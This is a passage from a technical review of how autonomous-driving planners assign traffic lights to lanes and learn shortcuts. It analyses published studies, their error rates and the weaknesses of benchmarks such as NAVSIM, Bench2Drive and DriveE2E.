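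The researchers labelled the markings in about 11,000 training images and 3,000 test images from DriveU. The detector found 90% of the markings in the test images, and 92% of its detections were correct. The complete method reached 96% accuracy at deciding which lights were relevant.

A plain round light is hard to match to a lane because its shape doesn't indicate a direction. Lane markings can also be worn, covered by snow or hidden under a queue of cars. When a car is waiting at the front of the left-turn lane, the nearest painted arrow may be underneath it.

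Arrow shapes on lights are also harder to recognise than colours. One of the detectors that Polley and colleagues trained on DriveU had an average precision of 0.61 when both colour and shape counted, and 0.72 when only colour did. In one example from their road tests, a detector classified arrow types missing from its training data as a round light and a straight-ahead arrow. A system that mistakes a red left arrow for a red straight-ahead arrow would assign the light to the wrong lane even if its matching rule were perfect.

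An earlier method by Langenberg and colleagues gave a neural network the positions of lights, lane lines and road arrows together. But people had annotated those positions by hand, as Polley and colleagues point out, so the results don't show how well the method would work with detection errors on the road.

### Predicted lane graphs

A third option is to predict the whole lane-by-light table from the camera images. *TopoMLP* first detects lane centrelines and traffic elements. It then joins the features of each lane and traffic element pair and uses a small network to predict whether the pair's table entry should be 1 or 0. *ImagineMap* (2024) uses a similar design.

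Errors can pass from one stage to the next. Suppose a system detects the car's lane 95% of the time, detects the red arrow 95% of the time, and links them correctly 95% of the time when it has both. If these chances are independent, the system produces the correct link in only 86% of scenes.

Training is also difficult because nearly every entry in the table is zero. A scene with 40 lanes and 8 lights has 320 possible links, of which perhaps 10 or 20 are real. The same imbalance makes small lights hard to learn, and *ImagineMap* uses the same remedy, focal loss. If focal loss does not correct the imbalance enough, the network will tend to leave out uncertain links, and a missing link is the error most likely to cause a false go.

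Published scores may be too favourable. *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* cites research showing that training and validation locations overlap substantially in datasets of this type. A network tested at a junction from its training data could rely partly on a memorised layout, which wouldn't help at a new junction.

### Predicting what each movement may do

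Zou and colleagues skip the table and predict directly whether the car may go straight, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. Each movement needs its own output because, in the left-turn example, the car must stop if it is turning left but may go if it is continuing straight.

The benchmark uses 23,904 training frames and 5,147 validation frames from OpenLane-V2. Each frame has four labels, for a total of 20,588 in the validation set. These labels provide fewer than 20,588 independent tests because successive frames often show the same lights at the same junction. At two frames per second, the validation frames cover about 43 minutes of driving.

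The results below are for subset A. TLD-READY is the arrow-matching method, and TopoPoint and One-Stage predict lane graphs. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained a general vision-language model further on this benchmark.

| Method | Stop-or-go accuracy | False-go rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' model | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| TLD-READY | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
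| TopoPoint | 86.8% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| One-Stage | 85.3% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 28.1% | 2.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, fine-tuned | 90.4% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, fine-tuned | 90.3% | 26.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not fine-tuned | 77.8% | 27.5% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, not fine-tuned | 67.0% | 36.0% | 32.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, not fine-tuned | 62.5% | 1.3% | 48.8% |

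Zou and colleagues don't state what share of the labels are "stop", but the earlier figure of about 24% follows from any row of the table. If $s$ is the share of "stop" labels, $a$ the accuracy, $g$ the false-go rate and $h$ the false-stop rate, then

$$1 - a = s\,g + (1 - s)\,h \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1 - a - h}{g - h}$$

For TopoPoint, this gives $(0.132 - 0.010)/(0.523 - 0.010) \approx 0.24$, and the other rows are consistent with this. Gemma and Nemotron score below the 76% that a program would get by always answering "go", and Qwen3.6 scores less than two points above it. Nemotron rarely gives a false go, but only because it so often answers "stop", and it never got all four movements right in any frame.

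Fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy, but the three fine-tuned models still permit more than a quarter of the forbidden movements. Swin-Tiny, a much smaller image network with no language ability, had a false-go rate of 18.3% on the same frames. So the models' problem doesn't seem to be a lack of general knowledge about traffic lights. However, the table includes no leading proprietary models, which might do better even without fine-tuning.

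The two lane-graph methods mark more than half of the forbidden movements as permitted, but only about 1% of the permitted ones as forbidden. Random mismatches would produce errors in both directions, though not necessarily in equal numbers, so this pattern looks more like missing links, where a movement is treated as having no signal. It could also come from the fallback that Zou and colleagues added. When the arrow-matching and lane-graph methods have no clear evidence for a direction, they use the signal for the car's approach to the junction as a whole. If that signal is a green light for straight-ahead traffic, the fallback would permit a left turn against a red arrow.

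Zou and colleagues attribute their model's advantage partly to avoiding errors passed between stages. That explanation fits poorly with the results for One-Stage, which predicts lanes, lights and links jointly but has the highest false-go rate in the table. The comparison also favours their model because it trained on exactly the labels used in the test, whereas the arrow-matching and lane-graph methods produced different outputs that the researchers had to convert.

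Swin-Tiny is a fairer comparison, because Zou and colleagues' model uses the same network to process the image and adds the light detector and the four movement queries. These additions lower the false-go rate from 18.3% to 13.7%, which means about 225 fewer false gos, but also lead to about 40 more false stops. They seem to help with forbidden movements in particular, but they hardly change the share of frames with every output correct, which rises from 80.2% to 80.3%.

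According to the abstract, direct prediction helps most at complex junctions with several signals. That would be the most relevant finding for cluttered scenes, but the main results don't separate frames by number of signals. The labels are also least informative in the hardest scenes. Zou and colleagues removed severely ambiguous frames, and where they could not reliably match a signal to a movement, they used the label "none", which counts as "go". A cautious "stop" prediction in such a case would be scored as a false stop.

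### Does a planner need correct assignment?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether assignment matters for driving by overriding VAD's planner with a simple stopping rule on nuScenes, as described earlier. They also report results for a version of VAD trained on traffic elements and lane links, without the stopping rule.

| Version of VAD | Path error at 3 s | Collisions within 2 s | Collisions within 3 s |
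|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 m | 0.17% | 0.41% |
| Stops for any red light within 30 m | 1.43 m | 0.38% | 0.76% |
| Stops only for its own lane's red lights | 1.07 m | 0.24% | 0.35% |
| Trained on traffic elements and lane links | 0.92 m | 0.21% | 0.26% |

The harm from obeying every red light is fairly clear. The path error rises, and if the collision rates are shares of the 6,019 validation samples, collisions within three seconds rise from about 25 to about 46. The benefit of obeying only the lights for the car's own lane is much less certain. This rule prevents only about four collisions within three seconds, and its two-second collision rate is higher than the original VAD's. Matching lights to the correct lanes seems mainly to avoid the harm of obeying every red light.

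The rule may also work poorly even when the light is assigned to the correct lane. Its 30 m limit is slightly too short for a car braking gently from 50 km/h, and a fixed rule might stop a car that has already entered the junction when its light turns red.

Zhang and colleagues also gave VAD a text description of its own lane's links. Links predicted by *TopoMLP* worked as well as human annotations, with an average path error of 0.62 m and a collision rate of 0.16% in both cases. These results seem to suggest that assignment is nearly solved, which is hard to reconcile with false-go rates above 50% for lane-graph methods, even allowing for different predictors and data.

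More likely, assignment errors barely affect these scores. VAD had a path error of 0.63 m and a collision rate of 0.16% when it was given a description of which lanes connect but not the lights, compared with 0.62 m and 0.18% when it was given the lights for its lane but not the lane connections. If leaving out the lights changes the scores so little, getting some of them wrong won't change them much either.

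Closed-loop results are more encouraging but no easier to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues gave DriveTransformer the text about the car's lane connections and signals, its driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 63.5 to 68.3, and the share of routes it completed without an infraction rose from 35.0% to 39.6%. The gains could come from either the connections or the signals, and the scores cover every kind of infraction, not just running red lights.

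### A separate module or assignment inside the network

To help a planner obey the right light, engineers can add a separate recognition module or train the planner to match lights to lanes itself. Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues (2025) tested a separate module with two language-model planners, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*. The module detects lights and signs in the camera images and adds a short message to the planner's text input, such as "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!"

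To decide which light is relevant, the module takes a majority vote over the detected colours. If there is no clear majority, it picks red over yellow and yellow over green. The module doesn't use lane information, so this isn't really signal assignment. In the left-turn example, three of the five lights are green, so the module would output green to the planner.

The module then smooths its answer over the current frame and the two before it. Each colour $c$ gets a score

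$$W(c) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} (3 - k)\, S(c)\, \mathbf{1}[f_{n-k} = c]$$

where $f_{n-k}$ is the colour chosen $k$ frames ago, the last factor is 1 if that colour was $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection. After two green frames, a single red frame scores 9 against 6 for green, so the module switches to red at once. After two red frames, a single green frame scores 6 against 9, so it waits for another. This is a sensible bias if a detection flickers. It can't correct a wrong match that lasts for several frames.

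Even so, the module reduced red-light violations in the CARLA simulator.

| Planner | Without module | Traffic lights only | Lights and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 5.86 | 5.11 | 4.22 |
| BEVDriver | 3.74 | 1.34 | 1.65 |

The figures are averages over short, medium and long routes. BEVDriver's 64% drop in red-light violations with the lights-only version is the strongest result, especially because the planner also completed more of each route and so probably met more lights. LMDrive's violations fell by 13% with lights only and by 28% with signs as well. The extra improvement from adding signs is odd, since sign messages alone reduced these violations by only 1%. Schmidt and colleagues averaged three repetitions of each experiment, but some of the difference could still be chance.

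The vote itself seems to help, presumably because most of the lights detected in these simulated scenes agreed with the relevant one. Without it, the overall driving score fell from 46.1 to 43.1 for LMDrive and from 48.7 to 46.7 for BEVDriver. The results are good evidence that the two planners were not making full use of traffic lights, but weak evidence about junctions where neighbouring lanes have different signals.

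A separate module that actually matched lights to lanes would let engineers measure its false-go rate, inspect its output after an incident and correct a single junction in its map without retraining the planner. Computing time is probably not a serious obstacle, since adding predicted lane links and their text encoding slowed VAD only from 5.7 to 5.4 frames per second.

Even when a light is matched to the correct lane, the planner can fail to obey it. DriveZero's planner received each light's state already attached to the right part of the map and still ran some red lights. A rule applied after the planner can override an unsafe path, and Zhang and colleagues mention SafetyNet as a system with such a fallback layer. But the override also makes any matching error more serious, as happened with the rule that stopped for every red light.

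A planner trained to match lights to lanes itself doesn't have to rely on a fixed message from a separate program. It can keep its uncertainty about a light and combine it with the lane layout and the planned route. VADv2, for example, trains its internal traffic-light tokens to encode both the light's state and whether it affects the car. But the planner may not use this information, even if the tokens predict it well. Without such training, the network can learn the correct match only by copying the human path, and many wrong matches are consistent with the same path.

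The two approaches can be combined so that the car stops if either one forbids the movement. As a rough illustration, if the errors of Zou and colleagues' model and TLD-READY were independent, the combined false-go rate would be $0.137 \times 0.302 \approx 4.1\%$, and the false-stop rate would rise to about 5.4%. That would be a good trade-off in most traffic. In practice, the errors would overlap because both methods use the same camera image, and glare that hides the arrow from one would probably hide it from the other. A stored map is a better check in that situation because it still contains the arrow.

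## When the system follows other cues instead of the signal

Even a planner that has matched the red arrow to the left-turn lane may drive off, because it learned in training to rely on other cues. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict what the human driver did, and many cues besides the light help it do so. The car ahead usually moves off when the light turns green, and the cars in the next lane often do too. A car that was stationary a moment ago is probably still stationary. The route command is also informative, since a driver turning left often has to wait longer than one going straight.

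### Why a network can score well without reading the light

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 recorded moments at traffic lights, with these invented counts:

| Light for the car's lane | Cars in the next lane | What the driver did | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Waiting | Waited | 480 |
| Green | Moving | Went | 480 |
| Red | Moving | Waited | 20 |
| Green | Waiting | Went | 20 |

A network that ignores the light and copies the next lane would be right in 960 of the 1,000 moments. All of its false gos come from the third row, where the next lane has a green and the car's own lane doesn't. In the left-turn example, this happens whenever the straight-ahead traffic goes first, so a network with 96% accuracy in training could run the red arrow every time, perhaps after a full stop, as in some of NHTSA's crash reports.

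Training would correct this if the network could read the light perfectly, because it would then be right in all 1,000 moments. Suppose instead that it gets the colour right only 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the traffic.

| Rule | False gos | False stops | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the next lane | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Follow the light as the network reads it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
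| Go only if both cues permit it | 2 | 68 | 70 |

With these numbers, no rule based on the two cues makes fewer errors than copying the next lane. When the next lane is moving and the light looks red, the light is actually red in 18 moments and green in 48, so going is correct more often than stopping. Following the light makes fewer errors than copying the next lane only when the reading is more than 96% reliable. Anything that makes a light harder to read, such as small size or clutter, therefore also favors using a shortcut.

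Going only when both cues permit it would cut false gos from 20 to 2. Ordinary imitation training still wouldn't favour this rule, because it weights false stops and false gos equally and the rule makes more errors in total. The rule is better than copying the next lane only if a false go is treated as more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false stop.

The best-known experiments on shortcuts concern the car's own speed, past movements and route. Their results make it reasonable to expect that a planner would also copy cars in the next lane, but the experiments didn't test this.

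### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. It compares two networks that receive the same images of the road and dashboard, except that the dashboard is masked for the second. A lamp on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the lamp is on. This works on recordings, where the lamp and the braking always go together. On the road, the lamp can't come on until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network has less information but drives better because it can't rely on the lamp.

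de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. A network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than one that didn't, but it scored lower when it played the game itself. Because the two networks had the same design and learned from the same games, this is good evidence that the extra cue caused the harm.

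De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from an earlier study in the video game GTA V, which compared two networks, only one of which received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted recorded driving better. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance the other network did, and it averaged more interventions (2.94 compared with 1.30) and more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, which seems a little overstated because the results varied widely between runs.

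*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this variant the copycat problem. A network that sees several past frames can infer the previous action and repeat it. If a light turns red in front of a moving car, such a network may keep driving.

### The tendency to stay stopped

The car's current speed can mislead a network even if the network receives no past data. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has two frames per second. In 59 of the 60 frames, the correct next action is to stay put. A network that stays put whenever its speed is zero is right in 98% of these frames, but in closed loop, where it controls the car, it never starts moving again after a stop.

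In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) tested a network in the CARLA simulator that received one camera image and the car's speed. It stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, which they named the inertia problem. Hiding the speed wouldn't be a good remedy, because the network needs it to decide how hard to accelerate or brake.

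Inertia causes false stops, so it can't explain why a car sets off under a red arrow. But it can hide a network's failure to use the light, because a car stopped at a red light behaves correctly whether the network is responding to the light or to the car's own zero speed.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages the image features to include causes of stopping such as traffic lights. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues argue in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) that this approach leads to many collisions, probably because it overcorrects. They instead trained the first stage of their network to predict "stop" or "go", with labels based on the actual reason for stopping, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or another vehicle. The second stage used this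 prediction to steer, accelerate and brake. They also added random noise to the speed and controls that the network received.

According to Cultrera and colleagues, the stop-or-go training almost eliminated inertia. They also found that some cars that seemed to suffer from inertia had a different problem. A network that mistakes part of the scene for a red light will wait just as long as one that has learned to stay stopped. (A later section covers edits that separate a shortcut from a misread light.)

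### Route points and averaged speeds

A planner can also use its route instructions as a shortcut. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger examined CARLA planners that receive target points, positions in the centre of the lane about 30 m apart. TransFuser completed 84% of its routes on average with target points, but only 56% with plain commands such as "turn right".

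When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, its planned path bent straight towards the nearest target point. This brings the car back into its lane if the point is close, but if the point is around a corner, the car cuts the corner and can end up in the opposing lane.

In one such case, TransFuser's auxiliary head mapped the road fairly accurately, so the network had the information it needed, but its planned path followed the target point instead. A planner could ignore a correctly detected red arrow in the same way.

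Jaeger and colleagues suspected that average pooling made the road layout hard for the planner to use. Replacing the pooling with attention lowered collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras lowered them further, to 0.10. Part of this shortcut therefore came from the network's design, so engineers can reduce it without removing the cue.

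Jaeger and colleagues also found a bias that affects driving at green lights. The program that supplied the training drives always aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but TransFuser planned speeds anywhere from 0 to 29. In one example, it approached a green light at 20.5 km/h. They explain this speed as an average of the possible futures, since the light might turn red. A car that slows down for a green light may therefore have read it correctly.

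Averaging also has benefits. When a modified version of the planner always picked the most likely of the four speeds, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. Weighting the speeds by their probabilities reduced this to 0.83.

### Signs of shortcuts in current planners

Some benchmarks still give high scores to planners that receive no images. On the first version of NAVSIM, a small network that receives only the car's own state scores 65.6, according to figures collected by Zhang and colleagues. The camera planner LTF scores 84.1 and the human driver 94.8. A similar small network, AD-MLP, has a success rate of zero in closed-loop testing on Bench2Drive. These results show that an open-loop benchmark would reward camera planners for relying on the car's own state, but not that the planners do so.

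The nuScenes results give a weaker hint of causal confusion. ORION, which receives the car's own state, has an average path error of 0.34 m, less than half of VAD's 0.72 m, but its collision rate is higher (0.37% compared with 0.22%). Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the two planners differ in so many other ways that the car's own state may have nothing to do with it.

Other 2026 studies report different accidental cues. Holtz and colleagues suspect that their planner memorised irrelevant landmarks, and *Fail2Drive* describes a planner that swerved around a mailbox because of where the mailbox stood. None of these experiments kept a light the same while changing the traffic around it, so they don't show how much a current planner relies on neighbouring cars at a red light.

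### Running a red light without a perception error

The policy that ran red lights in *DriveZero* was a version of DriveRL, the policy whose driving the camera planner later copies. It received each light's state directly rather than through camera images, so a perception error is not a plausible explanation for the violations.

DriveRL never copies human drivers. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in simulation and adjusting them to earn more of a numerical reward. So a shortcut learned from imitation can't be the cause of its violations. In the run with a violation rate of 3.88%, the policy had no reward for respecting red lights.

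DriveRL might run red lights because of the reward used in its main training. A collision subtracts 1 point and reaching a goal adds 0.5, while the other terms cover things such as comfort, speeding and staying in lane. Future rewards lose 1% of their value for each 0.2-second step, so waiting ten seconds at a red light before reaching the goal reduces the value of the bonus from 0.50 to about 0.30. On an empty road, running the light avoids that loss without a penalty.

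It's perhaps more surprising that the policy stopped as often as it did. It has a reason to avoid crossing traffic, and stopping at red lights helps it do that. The goal points may also have helped it stop during training, because they are positions the recorded car later reached. If the human driver waited at the light for the whole recording, the goals lie at or before the stop line, so the policy can stop there without using the light.

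In the benchmark tests, the goals come from the planned route instead. For a stationary car, they are normally 30 m and 60 m ahead, whatever the light shows. A policy that had learned to stop at its goals might therefore drive through a red light. *DriveZero* doesn't test whether this happens.

The 3.88% violation rate is hard to compare with a false-go rate because it covers scenes where the human driver complied, and some of these may not have had a red light. If only a quarter of the scenes had a red light, the policy would have run about 16% of the red lights it met.

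The red-light reward lowered the rate to 2.03%, but the six benchmark scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The benchmark ignores red-light violations, so obeying the lights earned no points, but this doesn't explain why the scores fell. The policy may have made less progress, or the new reward may have interfered with other skills. *DriveZero* gives only the total scores for this comparison.

The final version of DriveRL has no red-light reward either. The camera planner copies its paths and learns to score candidate paths on six criteria, none of which involves traffic lights. On the second version of NAVSIM, DriveRL's traffic-light compliance is 99.6% in the first stage and 98.1% in the second. LTF, which learned from human drivers, scores the same in both stages. These scores barely differentiate a planner that copied people who stop at red lights from a policy that had no reward for stopping.

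### Slower driving on Bench2Drive

If planners have been following the traffic instead of the lights, giving them better information about lights should make them wait more often. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues added traffic elements and lane connections to two planners, both planners' efficiency scores on Bench2Drive fell by about a fifth. The score compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic.

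| Planner | Efficiency | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 157.9 | 42.3 | 15.0% |
| VAD with additions | 125.6 | 56.4 | 21.3% |
| DriveTransformer | 100.6 | 63.5 | 35.0% |
| DriveTransformer with additions | 82.5 | 68.3 | 39.6% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction of "over-aggressive behaviors" in planners that had given too little weight to traffic rules. The higher driving scores make this plausible. But the researchers also attribute these behaviors to "efficiency-dominated objectives", which is odd because both planners learn mainly by imitation.

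Their results do not count red lights run or unnecessary stops at green ones. A planner that became hesitant at every junction would also lose efficiency. In the invented example, the most cautious rule similarly made 68 false stops to avoid 18 false gos. The lower efficiency is therefore only weak evidence that the original planners were ignoring red lights.

### Whether more data or better rewards remove shortcuts

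Shortcuts won't necessarily disappear as companies collect more driving data. In the invented example, the next-lane rule would still be right 96% of the time with ten times as many recordings in the same proportions. The extra recordings would help only if they made the network better at reading lights.

Choosing the right recordings could help more. If engineers gave each moment in the third row twelve times its normal weight, the 18 correctly read reds would count as 216, against 48 misread greens. Waiting would then be the better choice, even if the network read the light no more accurately. But the car would also make more false stops in ordinary traffic.

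The experimental evidence on whether more data helps is mixed. Codevilla and colleagues found that additional demonstrations helped less after a certain amount and could worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings. They attribute this to routine driving accumulating faster than variety.

Jaeger and colleagues had more success when they tripled their training data by driving the same routes again with different traffic. The driving score in unfamiliar towns rose from 54 to 60. Varying the traffic on a route could weaken an accidental link between a light and the cars around it. However, the larger dataset also tripled the amount of training, and the score varied by about 6 points between training runs.

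Their final planner, TransFuser++, ran 0.04 red lights per kilometre in those towns, compared with 0.20 for their version of TransFuser. The program that supplied the training drives ran 0.02. This is the best evidence here that a planner trained by imitation can come close to the program it imitates at red lights, at least in simulation and at speeds below 35 km/h. TransFuser++ combines more data with several changes to the network and its training, so it's unclear which of them lowered the rate.

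Reinforcement learning removes the incentive to copy accidental features of human driving, but the policy can still learn behavior that the reward doesn't discourage. DriveRL scored higher than the recorded human drives in all six benchmark tests, though it was trained without a reward for stopping at red lights. Adding such a reward reduced violations, but a camera-based planner with the same reward would still have to recognize the light's state from images.

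Researchers have also tried to identify the misleading cue and remove it. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then let it act with different subsets, or asked an expert about selected situations, to find which inputs mattered. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the starting conditions and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this method never hides an input that the expert used.

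Pfrommer and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. It requires a representation in which each input stands for a separate property of the scene. The features of an end-to-end planner rarely separate properties this cleanly, and the same numbers may encode both the red arrow and the car moving off beside it.

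## How to test whether clutter causes errors

Small signals, interference between objects, wrong signal assignment and shortcuts are reasons to expect more errors in cluttered scenes. To find out whether clutter causes errors, a tester has to change the number of distractors and keep everything else the same. The common benchmarks for end-to-end planners instead compare planners on a fixed set of scenes, and most provide little information about traffic lights even in simple scenes.

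### What nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive measure

nuScenes scores only a planner's path error and collision rate, although 58% of its validation samples contain at least one light or sign. The two measures can disagree. In the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, BEV-Planner has a lower average path error than UniAD (0.46 m compared with 0.69 m) but four times the collision rate (0.49% compared with 0.12%).

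The second version of NAVSIM does check whether the car runs a red light. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a test in two stages. In the first stage, the planner receives real camera images and plans the next four seconds. In the second, it receives rendered images from positions that a car might have reached by then, and the positions closest to the end of its first plan count the most. The score for each scene is

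$$\text{score} = C \cdot D \cdot O \cdot L \cdot \frac{5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E}{16}$$

The first four terms penalise collisions that are the car's fault ($C$), leaving the drivable area ($D$), driving in the wrong direction ($O$) and running a red light ($L$). The others reward progress ($P$), keeping enough time to avoid a collision ($T$), staying in lane ($K$) and two kinds of comfort ($H$ and $E$). The final score multiplies the results of the two stages.

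According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), $L$ is 0 if the car crosses a stop line under a red light and 1 otherwise, so running a red light reduces the score for that scene to zero. However, according to *CodeWAM* (2026), the check covers only the red-light regions in the evaluator's data. A planner therefore can't lose points for running a red light that is missing from that data.

The score also excuses any violation that the recorded human driver committed in the same scene. If $m$ is the planner's result on one of the terms and $m^{\text{human}}$ is the human driver's, the evaluator uses

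$$\tilde{m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m^{\text{human}} = 0 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter is a sensible way to handle bad labels. If the data assign the red light for straight-ahead traffic to a left-turn lane, a human who correctly turns left on a green arrow appears to run a red light, and it would be unfair to penalise a planner for doing the same. But the filter also gives full marks to a planner that ignores the lights in such a scene. Labelling errors are probably most common at junctions where it is hard to match signals to lanes, so the filter may remove some of the most useful tests. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide important failures.

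The table shows results from the benchmark's public leaderboard in March 2026. The constant-velocity program keeps the car's current speed and direction and receives no images. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that receives the true state of the scene instead of perceiving it.

| Planner | Traffic-light compliance, stage 1 | Traffic-light compliance, stage 2 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 99.3% | 98.0% | 11.4 |
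| LTF | 99.5% | 98.0% | 25.1 |
| NavFormer | 99.6% | 97.6% | 34.1 |
| DrivoR | 99.7% | 99.0% | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 99.5% | 98.4% | 56.6 |

The constant-velocity program can't detect traffic lights, yet it complies with them about as often as LTF does, and more often than NavFormer in the second stage. This is partly because many scenes have no red light that the car could reach in four seconds. Also, a car already waiting at a red light has a speed of zero, so the program keeps it there. In the left-turn example, the program would get full marks for waiting at the red arrow.

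The first stage has only 450 scenes, so the gap between 99.3% and 100% is about three scenes. PDM-Closed also falls short of 100%, which suggests that some of the remaining violations come from labelling errors or unavoidable situations. Eliminating all of LTF's violations would raise its overall score by only about 0.6 points, assuming they are unrelated to its other mistakes.

Cao and colleagues compared their scoring method with closed-loop simulation for 83 planners and found good agreement ($R^2 = 0.8$, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). But they left out traffic-light compliance because the simulator doesn't support it in closed loop. The planners also received the true state of the scene instead of images. The result is good evidence that the scoring method measures general driving, but it doesn't show that the method can identify planners that run red lights.

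Scores from NAVSIM's second version can be hard to compare because some papers apply the new formula to the first version's scenes and skip the second stage. *CodeWAM* reports such a single-stage result. This practice, which Cao and colleagues discourage, is probably why published scores for the same benchmark range from about 25 to about 90.

Bench2Drive's closed-loop routes are short, and each focuses on one type of traffic situation. The driving score falls if the car fails to finish a route or breaks a rule, but a planner can earn a partial score without completing any route successfully. For example, AD-MLP, the small network that receives no images, has a driving score of 18 and a success rate of zero. Both measures combine red-light violations with other errors, so a tester interested in lights needs the separate counts.

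### Replayed traffic at Beijing junctions

How often cars run red lights is easier to study at real junctions with realistic traffic. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator. It uses 800 short clips selected from 100 hours of video from cameras mounted high above the road, along with the recorded state of the traffic lights. In each clip, a simulated car driven by the planner being tested replaces one recorded vehicle. The other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to it.

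Each planner was trained on 400 clips and tested on 200 others. In one of the eight categories of clips, the car has to stop at a red light.

| Planner | Open-loop path error | Driving score | Success rate, all clips | Success rate, stopping at red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 77.6 | 47.0% | 100% |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 62.3 | 35.0% | 22.7% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 61.0 | 29.6% | 18.2% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 29.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |

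The planners differ far more on this test than on NAVSIM's traffic-light measure. UniAD succeeds in all of the red-light clips, while VAD succeeds in fewer than a quarter of them despite having the lowest path error in open loop. VAD and MomAD do worse at stopping for red lights than they do overall, although Yu and colleagues describe this as one of the simpler behaviours.

The red-light results come from very few clips. VAD's 22.7% and MomAD's 18.2% correspond to 5 and 4 successes out of 22 clips. UniAD's percentages for the eight categories imply a total of about 175 clips, including 18 with red lights, but its overall success rate corresponds to 94 successes out of 200. If the other 25 clips count as failures and four of them were red-light clips, UniAD's red-light success rate would be 82% instead of 100%, which is still much higher than VAD's.

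A car can also fail a clip without running the light, for instance by hitting another vehicle. Yu and colleagues don't report red-light violations separately.

They also measured driving scores after removing the road users that never appeared in the recorded car's cameras because something blocked the view. VAD's score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, but the score of another planner, TCP, fell from 48.5 to 46.7. These results show how hidden traffic affects driving but provide little evidence about visual clutter, because removing hidden road users would barely have changed what the planner saw unless it drove a different path from the recorded car.

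### Questions about perception and decisions

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 6,650 questions about images from a car's front camera. The questions cover individual objects, the scene as a whole and what the car should do, but the models don't drive. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

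| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the object that matters most for the decision | 67.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| Identify the state of a given object | 73.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 |
| Notice special factors, such as roadworks | 46.4 | 25.6 | 37.6 |
| Choose the best action | 57.0 | 49.5 | 54.7 |

The first task is the most relevant to clutter because a model has to pick out what matters from everything in view. The best result is only 68. But the object may be a pedestrian or vehicle instead of a light, and Tang and colleagues don't separate the results by the number of objects in the image. Newer models may also do better.

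Tang and colleagues found that a model's performance on perception questions was only weakly related to its performance on decision questions, with most correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that better perception doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. The correlations could also be weak because single questions are a noisy measure of how well a model understood a scene.

Tang and colleagues also tested models on 60 pairs of very similar scenes. If a model chooses the right action 57% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get both scenes right in about 32% of pairs ($0.57^2$). Nearly all the models got both scenes right less often than their own accuracy would predict. This would happen if a model relied on the shared background and gave both scenes the same answer when the correct answers differed. However, with 60 pairs, a rate of 32% has a standard error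 of about 6 percentage points, and Tang and colleagues report clear drops for only some of the smaller models.

### Adding distractors in steps

A direct test would start by adding distractors to one junction without changing the correct decision. In the left-turn example, the tester would fix the red arrow, the route, the weather and the movement of all other traffic, then run the scene with 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 added distractors. Repeating the series with a green arrow would measure false stops.

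Each type of distractor needs its own series, with a control to show which of its properties matters.

| Distractor type | What to add while the arrow is red | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Other lanes' lights | Green lights above the straight-ahead lanes | The same lights showing red |
| Distant lights | Green lights at junctions further along the road | The same lights switched off |
| Lookalikes | Tail lights, lit advertisements and coloured lamps | Grey objects of the same size |
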